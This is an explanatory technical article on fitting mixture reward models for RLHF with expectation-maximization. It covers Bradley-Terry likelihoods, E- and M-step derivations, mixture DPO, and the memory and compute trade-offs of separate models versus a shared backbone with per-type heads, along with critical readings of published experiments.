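# Training mixture reward models at language-model scale: shared backbones, adapters and the cost of EM

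## Mixture reward models and the steps of EM training

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements, then train a language model to write answers that earn high rewards. These two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

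A reward model usually has one reward function for everybody, but a mixture reward model has K. It assumes that the annotators who gave the judgements fall into K preference types, and that nobody recorded which annotator belongs to which type. Fitting the model therefore means finding the types and their reward functions at the same time. The standard tool is expectation-maximization (EM), which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin published in 1977 as a general method for models with a variable missing from the data. EM alternates between two steps. The E-step estimates each annotator's type while the reward functions stay fixed, and the M-step improves the reward functions while those estimates stay fixed. Both steps take seconds on a small statistical model but much longer on a neural network with billions of parameters, and most of the design choices in this field follow from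 that.

### One reward function for everybody

The data come as pairwise comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers and picks one; write $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. To link choices to rewards, nearly all work in this area uses a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced in 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

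Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the better answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. Comparisons therefore identify differences in reward but not its absolute level, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Fitting the model is then a classification problem, solved by choosing the $r$ that minimises the logistic loss, which is the sum of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over all comparisons.

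*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives a simple example of users with different tastes. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and a single reward function ends up scoring the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that in the extreme case, where half the population has exactly the opposite rewards to the other half, the pooled preference probability is 0.5 on every pair of answers, just as it would be if every user were indifferent.

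Unequal groups produce a different distortion, in which a single reward model understates the majority's preference and reverses the minority's. Suppose 80% of annotators choose the shorter answer nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose the longer answer nine times in ten. The shorter answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, so a single Bradley-Terry fit gives it a reward advantage of about 1.05. Its true advantage is 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority.

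Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured this with annotators that GPT-4 simulated, in two groups with different instructions about what to prefer. They trained single reward models on data with different proportions of the two groups:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
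| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the smaller group has already occurred at a 2:1 ratio. At more uneven ratios, the reward model does slightly worse for that group than random guessing, which would score 50%. The majority's accuracy rises by only a few points.

More data of the same kind would not help. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", which affects the choice but is not given to the reward model. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a single Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking ignores how much each choice matters to each person. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students,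 who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which makes its answers slightly better for most users but seriously harms the few who need the information.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds a lower bound on the loss. If every type has some minimum share on every prompt, the cross-entropy of any single reward function stays above this bound, even if a bigger network makes the function more flexible. The bound rises as the types' average choice probabilities move apart.

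The cleanest-looking measurements of how much accuracy is recovered by splitting raters into types come from toy experiments. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.9% accuracy for one pooled model and 67.9% for separate models per cluster. The experiment used 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, logistic regressions on fixed sentence embeddings as reward models, and k-means, a simpler clustering method than EM, to find the clusters. The paper also describes two of the three clusters as minorities, although each simulated group had 20 raters. The result illustrates how splitting can help, but it is little guide to what happens with a large reward model and real people.

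Once a developer has K reward functions, they can train a separate language model for each type or one model for everybody. For a single model, Chakraborty and colleagues train it to raise the reward of whichever type is currently worst off, while Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret of any type. Both options depend on first fitting the K reward functions correctly.

### The mixture likelihood and the two steps

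Let annotator $i$ have made $m_i$ comparisons, and let $z_i$ be that annotator's unrecorded type. The mixture weight $\eta_k$ is the share of type $k$ in the population. If the annotator belongs to type $k$, the Bradley-Terry probability of the $j$-th choice is

$$p_{ijk} = \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y_w^{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y_l^{ij})\big)$$

Given the type, the model treats the choices as independent, so their probabilities multiply. Since the type is unknown, the likelihood of everything the annotator did is an average over types:

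$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ijk}$$

Training should maximise $\sum_i \log L_i$. The sum inside the logarithm complicates this by coupling all K reward functions. If the types were known, the problem would separate into K ordinary reward-model fits, one per type. EM keeps most of that simplicity by using estimated types instead.

**The E-step.** Bayes' rule gives the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$, which statisticians call the responsibility:

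$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \eta_l \prod_j p_{ijl}}$$

The prompts an annotator saw could also be evidence about the annotator's type. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts reach annotators at random, so the probability of the prompts is the same under every type and cancels from the numerator and denominator. That is reasonable when a company hands out labelling tasks, but much less so when people write their own prompts, because a programmer and a novelist will differ in what they ask as well as in what they like.

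**The M-step.** For any non-negative weights $q_{ik}$ that sum to one over the types, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log L_i \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{\eta_k \prod_j p_{ijk}}{q_{ik}}$$

The two sides are equal exactly when $q_{ik} = \gamma_{ik}$. So the E-step lifts the bound until it touches the log-likelihood, and the M-step then holds the $\gamma_{ik}$ fixed and pushes the bound up. With the logarithm now inside the sum, the bound splits into two parts that have nothing to do with each other:

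$$\sum_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \log \eta_k \;+\; \sum_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log p_{ijk}$$

(A third part depends only on the $\gamma_{ik}$ and stays constant.) Only the left-hand part contains the mixture weights. Maximising it under the condition that the weights sum to one makes $\eta_k$ proportional to $\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$. The responsibilities of each annotator sum to one, so with $n$ annotators

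$$\eta_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik}$$

The new weight of a type is just its average responsibility. The other part contains only the reward functions, and maximising it means minimising

$$-\sum_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y_w^{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y_l^{ij})\big)$$

This is the ordinary logistic loss, with each comparison weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$ for reward function $k$. Existing reward-model code needs little change beyond adding a per-example weight.

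When the reward functions are neural networks, the M-step has no closed-form solution, so in practice it consists of some number of gradient steps. This is still valid because an update that raises the bound cannot lower the likelihood.

### Three choices from one annotator

Suppose an annotator belongs to one of two equally common types, A or B, and makes three choices. The current reward functions give those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 under type A, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 under type B.

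The mixture weights are equal, so they cancel. After the first choice alone, type A's responsibility is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. After all three, the products are 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 for A and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, so A's responsibility is 0.504 / 0.624 = 0.81. In the M-step, each of the three comparisons enters A's loss with weight 0.81 and B's loss with weight 0.19.

The mixture weights matter when there is this little evidence. If type A made up only 20% of the population, the same three choices would give it a responsibility of just 0.51. The weights soon matter much less as the number of choices grows. If each choice favours A over B by a factor of only 1.1, fifty choices together favour A by a factor of about 117, which gives A a responsibility of 0.99 when the types are equally common. A high responsibility doesn't show that the types themselves are sensible, because it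 depends entirely on the current reward functions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers the opposite extreme, where each user gives a single comparison and even the population's average utility cannot be recovered.

Some methods round the responsibilities to 0 or 1. Under this hard assignment, which Chakraborty and colleagues use, the annotator above belongs wholly to type A, and the three comparisons are not used to train B's reward function. Soft assignment keeps the responsibilities at 0.81 and 0.19. Chidambaram and colleagues prefer it because it is EM proper and has better theoretical guarantees. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assigns each user to the likeliest type but also counts them towards every other type with a small fixed weight, called the leak. The leak is there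 because a type with only a few users overfits to them, which makes the next E-step less reliable. The method also keeps the mixture weights fixed. Its users label single robot movements as good or bad, but it takes the same product over each user's labels.

When each annotator has fifty comparisons and the types differ noticeably, most responsibilities are close to 0 or 1, so hard and soft assignment do nearly the same thing. The choice between them matters for annotators with only a few comparisons, and early in training, when the reward functions are still similar.

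### Where the type attaches

The models so far assign a type to each person. This requires a dataset that records who made each comparison, and it assumes that a person's taste stays the same across prompts.

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches the type to a single comparison. The formulas are the same with $m_i = 1$, and the new mixture weights are averages over comparisons instead of annotators. The three choices above would get responsibilities for type A of 0.67, 0.58 and 0.60, each computed independently. This makes sense if the types are criteria more than people. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to a public dataset in which some comparisons were judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and one annotator could well contribute to both. Attaching types to comparisons is also the only option when the annotator's identity is missing. *A density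 estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) fitted an early mixture of this kind. It used two copies of one pretrained model, with a little random noise to make them differ, and recovered the separate preferences of two annotators from comparisons without names.

A single choice is weak evidence, so it rarely moves a responsibility far from the mixture weight. In one experiment, Bohne and colleagues fitted three types to comparisons that came from three criteria (sentiment, informativeness and grammar). The average responsibilities they report for the three types ended near 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. These values are all close to one third, although they interpret them as a clear separation. Per-annotator responsibilities would normally be far more decisive.

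The third arrangement predicts the type from the prompt. A gate, a small network, maps the prompt to mixture weights $\eta_k(x)$, which replace the constants $\eta_k$. Shen and colleagues use a gate, as do Bohne and colleagues in the MoE-DPO version of their method. The gate's weights serve as the prior, and the observed choice updates them through the same Bayes formula to give the responsibilities. In MoE-DPO, the M-step then trains the gate to predict those responsibilities. A gate works for a new user who has not made any comparisons yet, but it gives the same weights to any two people who type the same prompt unless it also receives information about the user. Bohne and colleagues allow user metadata as an input, and Shen and colleagues allow a second training stage in which the prompt comes with a description of what the user wants.

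### Reward functions made from language models

In a large reward model, the backbone is the pretrained network that turns a prompt and an answer into a hidden vector. The head is a small final layer, often a single vector of weights, that turns the hidden vector into a reward. An adapter is a small trainable correction to the backbone's weights, which stay frozen. The usual kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA.

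A reward function can also come without a head. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the usual goal of RLHF, to find a policy $\pi$ (the language model in training) that earns high reward without straying too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a constant $\beta$ that sets the penalty for straying. For any reward function the best policy has a known form: the reference probability of each answer times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

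$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ can't be computed in practice because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The remaining term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, is the implicit reward. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has made the chosen answer eight times as probable as it was under the reference model while leaving the rejected one unchanged, the reward gap is 0.5 × log 8 = 1.04. The predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is then 74%.

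In mixture DPO, each type gets its own policy and the implicit rewards go into $p_{ijk}$. Nothing else in EM changes. Chidambaram and colleagues start the K policies as copies of the same fine-tuned model. The similarly named *MixDPO* (2026) instead keeps one policy and lets $\beta$, the strength of a preference, vary at random, so it has no types with opposed tastes.

### Two engineering questions

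To compare resource requirements, suppose the backbone has 8 billion parameters and hidden vectors of 4,096 entries, there are K = 5 types, and 2,000 annotators each make 50 comparisons, for 100,000 in total. Each sequence, meaning a prompt together with one answer, is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each comparison has two sequences, so one pass over the data covers 200,000 sequences, or 200 million tokens. This is not far from the amount of data used in published work. In their larger experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 training users with 32 comparisons each.

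If the five types share no parameters, the M-step splits into five separate training runs, each over the whole dataset with its own weights, and the developer must train and store five 8-billion-parameter models. If they share a backbone, the runs merge into one joint optimisation that avoids most of this compute and storage, but the types can differ only in ways the heads or adapters can express. Intermediate designs also share part of the adapter.

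The other question is how often to recompute the responsibilities. There are only 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 of them, so they are easy to store, but every update to the reward functions makes them all slightly out of date. Refreshing one annotator's responsibilities exactly requires scoring that person's 50 comparisons under all five reward functions. This means processing 100 sequences, or 100,000 tokens, and doing so five times if the types share no backbone. When the type attaches to a single comparison, the batch already contains everything needed to compute the responsibility, so Bohne and colleagues recompute at every minibatch.

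Classical EM would keep the responsibilities fixed until the M-step has finished. Nothing forces that choice. Differentiating the log-likelihood of one annotator with respect to the reward parameters gives

$$\nabla \log L_i = \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \nabla \log p_{ijk}$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the M-step objective. A single gradient step with fresh responsibilities is therefore the same as a step of gradient ascent on the mixture likelihood, and EM departs from it only as the responsibilities go stale. Shen and colleagues skip the E-step and minimise the mixture loss directly, but Bohne and colleagues warn that doing so makes the gradients highly unstable. It is unclear why this would happen for a plain Bradley-Terry mixture, since EM with responsibilities refreshed at every batch follows the same gradient. The practical question is how stale the responsibilities can get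 before the loss in accuracy outweighs the saving in computation.

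## A separate full model for each preference type

The simplest design gives every type its own copy of the whole network, with no parameters in common. Write $\phi_k$ for the parameters of type $k$'s reward function. The part of the M-step objective that contains the reward functions is then a sum of K terms, and each $\phi_k$ appears in only one of them:

$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[-\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log p_{ijk}(\phi_k)\Big] \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\, \min_{\phi_k} \Big[-\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log p_{ijk}(\phi_k)\Big]$$

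Each term is a separate training problem. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that in mixture DPO, each term is the ordinary DPO loss with a weight on each comparison. A developer can run the K jobs at once on K machines or in turn on one, with the same result.

The jobs need to exchange only a little information, and only in the E-step. The machine that holds type $k$'s model scores the comparisons and returns one number per annotator, the sum of $\log p_{ijk}$ over that annotator's choices. In the running example, a laptop can compute the responsibilities from these numbers in a fraction of a second.

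### Memory for five copies

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of the network, and the memory it needs is several times the size of the model. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. Training in mixed precision also keeps a more exact copy of the weights, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to register very small updates. For the 8-billion-parameter backbone of the running example, this comes to:

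| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Total for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Weight, 32-bit copy | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 128 GB |

Training separate models for five preference types at once takes 640 GB, which is all the memory on a server with eight 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs). That leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results that the network stores during the forward pass and uses to compute gradients during the backward pass.

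Training the types one at a time reduces peak memory to 128 GB plus activations, but it takes longer and uses some disk space. To pause a type and later resume it exactly where it stopped, the developer has to save the 32-bit weights and both of Adam's averages, which take up 96 GB per type. A developer willing to restart the averages at every M-step can save only the weights.

Mixture DPO also needs the reference model. Its weights are frozen, so it takes only 16 GB, and all five types can share one copy. The developer can also compute the reference log-probabilities of all 200,000 answers once, store them, and remove the reference model from memory. After training, each of the five models needs only 16 GB for its weights, but keeping all five loaded at once still takes 80 GB.

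### Training cost under soft and hard assignment

Under soft assignment, each of the K models trains on all N comparisons, so the M-step processes K × N comparisons. Hard assignment sends each comparison to only one model, which keeps the total at N regardless of K.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. One pass of 200 million tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model is then about $9.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or a little under seven hours on one GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. If each M-step makes one pass over the data, the M-steps cost:

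| | Comparisons processed per M-step | GPU-hours per M-step | Five M-steps on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft assignment | 500,000 | 33 | 21 hours |
| Hard assignment | 100,000 | 6.7 | 4 hours |

Hard assignment saves nothing in the E-step, where every model still has to score every comparison.

Most of the extra computation under soft assignment is avoidable. An annotator with a responsibility of 0.001 for type B contributes almost nothing to B's gradient, but processing that annotator's comparisons takes as much computation as processing anyone else's. Skipping every pair of annotator and type whose responsibility is below some small threshold brings the computation per pass close to N when most responsibilities are near 0 or 1, as they tend to be when each annotator has made fifty comparisons. Another option is to draw one type at random for each annotator, using the responsibilities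 as probabilities, and train only that type's model on the annotator's data. This reduces the computation to exactly N per pass. The expected gradient is the same as under soft assignment, but individual gradients are noisier.

The K-fold increase in computing time therefore matters less than it first appears, but it is harder to avoid storing K models.

### Sixty simulated users and two reward models

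The hard-assignment algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues starts from K pretrained reward models and repeats two steps. It first assigns each user to the type whose reward model gives the highest joint probability to all of that user's choices, $\prod_j p_{ijk}$. This product does not include the mixture weights, so a large type gets no advantage over a small one. The algorithm then trains each reward model with the ordinary logistic loss on the users assigned to it.

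Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, as the base model. GPT-4 simulated the users, following one of two opposite instructions. In the first dataset, one group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In the second, one group preferred concise answers and the other very informative ones. In the third, one group preferred friendly, funny answers and the other unfriendly ones. Each dataset had 60 users for training, 30 per group, and 20 more for testing. After the fourth iteration every user was in the right cluster, and the paper reports similar results on all three datasets.

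This shows that the procedure works, but on about the easiest kind of clustering problem. Because the two groups have opposite tastes, a slight difference between the two reward models is enough to sort the users. Suppose that by chance one model starts with a few more of the users who like simple answers, and after one M-step it gives a typical choice of theirs a probability of 0.55, while the other model gives it 0.45. Over twenty such choices, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first model is $(0.55/0.45)^{20}$, or about 55 to 1. Further iterations then make the clusters purer. The experiment also used the correct number of types from the start and two groups of equal size. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the group sizes, up to ten to one, only to show how a single reward model fails.

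They then trained one policy on the two learned reward functions, always improving the reward of the worse-off group. On the first dataset, GPT-4 preferred this policy's answers to the base model's 57.5% of the time when judging for the first group and 60% for the second. A policy trained on a single reward model, with balanced data, got 56% and 52%. The test used 50 prompts, so the eight-point gain for the second group amounts to about four prompts.

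The algorithm gives each type its own parameters, but Chakraborty and colleagues do not specify whether the two reward models were full copies of the 7-billion-parameter network or smaller trainable parts on top of a shared one. We therefore don't know how much memory the experiment needed. The clustering result would probably be much the same either way, so the experiment is weak evidence for full copies in particular.

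### Four countries and four policies

EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, is mixture DPO with a full copy of the fine-tuned language model for each of the K preference types. Each type starts with a mixture weight of 1/K. The method outputs K language models and the responsibilities for each annotator.

Copies that start out identical can't separate by themselves. Their implicit rewards all start at zero, so every choice has probability 0.5 under every type, all responsibilities equal 1/K, and each copy would receive the same training. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by clustering the users with K-means.

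Their larger experiment uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international poll questions with the distribution of answers in each country. They simulated users from Britain (15% of users), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each user answers 32 questions, each in one of several wordings that GPT-4 produced. The simulation draws the user's chosen answer from their country's poll distribution and picks the rejected answer at random from the other options. When asked whether to use the army against drug traffickers, for example, a Mexican user supports it with probability 84%, opposes it with probability 13%, and otherwise declines to answer. The 1,500 training users produce 48,000 comparisons, and another 400 users are used for testing.

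Chidambaram and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on eight 80 GB H100 GPUs and ran EM for five iterations. They used RMSprop, which keeps one running average per parameter where Adam keeps two, so by the accounting above it needs 12 bytes per parameter instead of 16. One run of DPO took about 15 minutes. If a run means one M-step for one policy, training four policies for five iterations would take about five hours, compared with 15 minutes for a single model. Chidambaram and colleagues note that memory grows in proportion to K, and that computing time grows at least that fast because more types may also take more iterations to converge.

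They compared EM-DPO with three alternatives. Vanilla DPO trains one model on everybody. Cluster DPO first groups users by the average embedding of the texts they preferred, then trains one model per cluster. True-label DPO knows each user's country. For each country the score comes from whichever policy has the highest average reward margin on that country's test data, where the margin is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected answer. The table gives accuracy, with the margin in brackets:

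| Method | Policies | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | 1 | 68.1% (0.61) | 73.2% (1.14) | 75.4% (1.19) | 75.4% (1.19) |
| Cluster DPO | 2 | 70.2% (0.75) | 71.8% (1.23) | 74.7% (1.31) | 76.5% (1.16) |
| EM-DPO | 4 | 71.0% (0.85) | 71.5% (1.47) | 74.7% (1.56) | 76.7% (1.62) |
| True-label DPO | 4 | 70.3% (0.73) | 74.0% (1.30) | 73.8% (1.23) | 77.9% (1.18) |

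Average accuracy across the four countries barely differs, at 73.0% for vanilla DPO, 73.3% for Cluster DPO, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% with true labels. The evaluation used 256 examples, and even if that means 256 per country, each country's accuracy has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Britain, the smallest group, gains the most from EM-DPO, as one would expect if pooling hurts small groups, but its gain of 2.9 points is only about one standard error.

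The dataset also limits how much a method can gain over a single model by recovering users' countries. Knowing every user's country raises average accuracy by only one point, so the four countries must have the same favourite answer on most of these questions, even if their preferences differ slightly.

EM-DPO's reward margins are 29% to 39% larger than vanilla DPO's and also exceed those of the models trained with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO finds structure within the countries that the labels miss, but other explanations are possible. Doubling all of a model's implicit rewards doubles its margins without changing its accuracy, so the larger margins may only mean that five rounds of EM moved the policies further from the reference model. Choosing the best policy on the test data also favours EM-DPO, which takes the highest of four margins, over Cluster DPO,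 which takes the higher of two, and vanilla DPO, which has only one. Counting how many users were assigned to the same type as their compatriots would test the suggestion more directly, but Chidambaram and colleagues do not report this.

### What the simulated users leave out

In both experiments the preference types exist because the simulation put them there. All 30 users in one of the GPT-4 groups follow the same instruction. In the polling data the fit to the model's assumptions is even closer. If a country's poll gives answer $a$ a share $s_a$ and answer $b$ a share $s_b$, and the simulation draws the rejected answer uniformly from the remaining options, then among the comparisons between these two answers $a$ wins with probability

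$$\frac{s_a}{s_a + s_b} = \sigma(\log s_a - \log s_b)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the logarithm of the poll share as the reward. Everyone in a country has the same reward function, and each answer is an independent draw from the distribution it defines. In the army example, a Mexican user prefers support to opposition with probability 0.84/0.97, or 87%.

A real Mexican's answers to 32 questions are correlated, unlike 32 independent draws from the national poll. Someone conservative about religion is likely to be conservative about the family too, and may agree with a conservative Briton more often than with a neighbour. Real annotators could therefore fall into types that cut across countries, or lie along a continuum with no natural groups. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are most likely continuous, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation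 in fields such as psychometrics and economics.

The evidence so far therefore comes from two rather extreme cases: simulated groups that want opposite things, which EM sorts easily, and simulated groups that want similar things, where sorting hardly affects accuracy. Real annotators are probably somewhere in between; they share a view of what makes an answer good but disagree about some of the rest. Whether the types share parameters also matters most in this middle case.

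### Small types and general answer quality

Training a separate full model for each preference type lets every layer adapt to that type's preferences, including the layers that determine which features of an answer the model represents. The types also cannot interfere with each other, because no gradient from one type updates another type's parameters. If one type's training diverges, the developer can rerun that job alone.

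But much of what a reward model learns is common to all types, since nearly everybody prefers an answer that is correct, complete and on topic. With full copies, each model has to learn these shared preferences separately, from its own weighted data. The weights $\gamma_{ik}$ add up to roughly $\eta_k N$ comparisons for type $k$, so in the running example a type with a 5% share has the equivalent of about 5,000 of the 100,000 comparisons from which to learn both its own preferences and the shared ones. Soft assignment does not help, because although it sends all 100,000 comparisons through the small type's model, 95% of the total weight goes to the other types' models.

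Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examine how separate training hurts small groups. For a linear reward on $d$ fixed features, the error bound for a model trained on one group is of order $\sqrt{d/N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. The bound for a group with 5% of the data is therefore about 4.5 times ($\sqrt{20}$) as large as it would be with all of the data.

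They also compared separate reward models with models that share a layer below the group-specific heads. After training a policy on the learned rewards, they scored how well its answers suited the minority. On film reviews the separate models did worse at every minority share from 1% to 20%. With a 1% minority, for example, the policy scored 0.59 with separate models and 0.69 with the shared layer, while a policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. On grade-school maths problems, where the minority wanted answers that teach by asking guiding questions, the order depended on the size of the group:

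| Minority share | Separate reward models | Shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

We would expect this pattern if sharing helps a type with little data and restricts a type with enough. But these results don't establish 15% as a general threshold for the crossover. The separate models' score falls from 0.24 to 0.14 as the minority grows from 1% to 5%. More data should not lower the score, so the results probably vary a good deal between training runs. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the method the group labels, so it had no E-step that could introduce errors, and the reward models were the size of GPT-2, with fewer than a billion parameters.

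When the types are unknown, small groups have a further problem. EM may reassign annotators from a small type with a poor reward function to a larger type whose model is better at recognising good answers. The small type then has even less data to learn from. Kim and colleagues added their leak to reduce this problem.

A partial remedy that keeps the full copies is to train one reward model on all the comparisons, copy it K times, and use EM only to specialise the copies. Each copy then inherits what the first model learned about general answer quality from all 100,000 comparisons, and has to learn only how its type differs from the average. But the copy for a minority with opposite tastes would start out ranking many answers the wrong way round for that minority, and long training on a few thousand comparisons could still erode what the copy inherited. Because the copies start out identical,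 they would also need something to make them differ.

Neither clustering experiment shows whether the flexibility of full copies justifies the memory they use, because neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Chidambaram and colleagues ran a version with shared parameters on the same data. Bohne and colleagues did compare full copies with separate heads on one backbone.

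## One shared backbone with a reward head for each type

When all K preference types share one backbone, the only parameters a type has to itself are those of its head. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the hidden vector that the backbone computes from a prompt and an answer, and $w_k$ for the weights of type $k$'s head. Then

$$r_k(x,y) = w_k \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

In the running example $\phi$ has 4,096 entries, so five heads have 20,480 weights in total, compared with 40 billion for five full copies. Computing $\phi$ takes most of the compute and happens only once per answer, so scoring the answer under another type takes just one more dot product.

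The types therefore share the same features and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Suppose $\phi$ had two entries, warmth and brevity, and one answer is warmer than the other by 1 and less brief by 1. A head with weights (2, 0.5) gives the warmer answer a reward advantage of 1.5, which means an 82% chance of being preferred. A head with weights (0.5, 2) gives it an advantage of −1.5, which means an 18% chance. If the two types are equally common, an annotator who picks the warmer answer gets a responsibility of 0.82 for the first type.

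The developer can freeze the backbone and train only the heads, or train everything together. These turn out to be quite different problems.

### Logistic regressions on frozen features

With a frozen backbone, a comparison enters the training only through the difference between the features of the two answers, $\delta_{ij} = \phi(x_{ij}, y_w^{ij}) - \phi(x_{ij}, y_l^{ij})$. Type $k$'s part of the M-step becomes

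$$\min_{w_k} \; -\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log \sigma(w_k \cdot \delta_{ij}) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The sum is a logistic regression on the feature differences, weighted by the responsibilities, and the last term is an optional penalty on large weights. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j p_{ijk}(1-p_{ijk})\, \delta_{ij}\delta_{ij}^{\top} + \lambda I$$

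No term in the M-step loss for the heads curves downwards in any direction, so the problem is convex and every local minimum is a global one. This M-step can run to the optimum, whereas a full network's M-step stops after some number of gradient steps. EM as a whole is still not convex, because the responsibilities depend on the heads. Two starting points can therefore lead to different groupings of the annotators, even when the heads are fitted optimally to each grouping.

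The regressions also take little compute. If the developer has stored the features, one gradient over 100,000 comparisons and five heads takes about 8 billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in roughly a second. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM this way, with 19 linear heads on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone. They saved the features and fitted the heads on an ordinary processor with scikit-learn, a standard statistics library. Only the gate that combines the heads needed a GPU, and one was enough. ArmoRM's heads predict labelled attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, so it has no hidden types and no E-step.

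The penalty is essential for small types. In the running example, a type with a 5% share has about 5,000 comparisons and a head with 4,096 weights. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear rule with $d$ weights can almost always fit fewer than $2d$ points perfectly when $d$ is large, provided the points are in general position and their labels are random. Here $2d$ is 8,192, so the head could probably fit all 5,000 choices even if the annotators had flipped coins. Without a penalty, its weights would keep growing until it gave every one of those choices a probability near 1. The next E-step would then give those annotators responsibilities near 1 for this type, effectively locking in the first assignment whether or not they have anything in common.

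*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that penalties help. In its experiment, which trained only the last layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 2,048 features, a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero improved test accuracy by at least 3%. That experiment fit a single reward function to all of the data. A small type in a mixture, which has less data, should need the penalty more.

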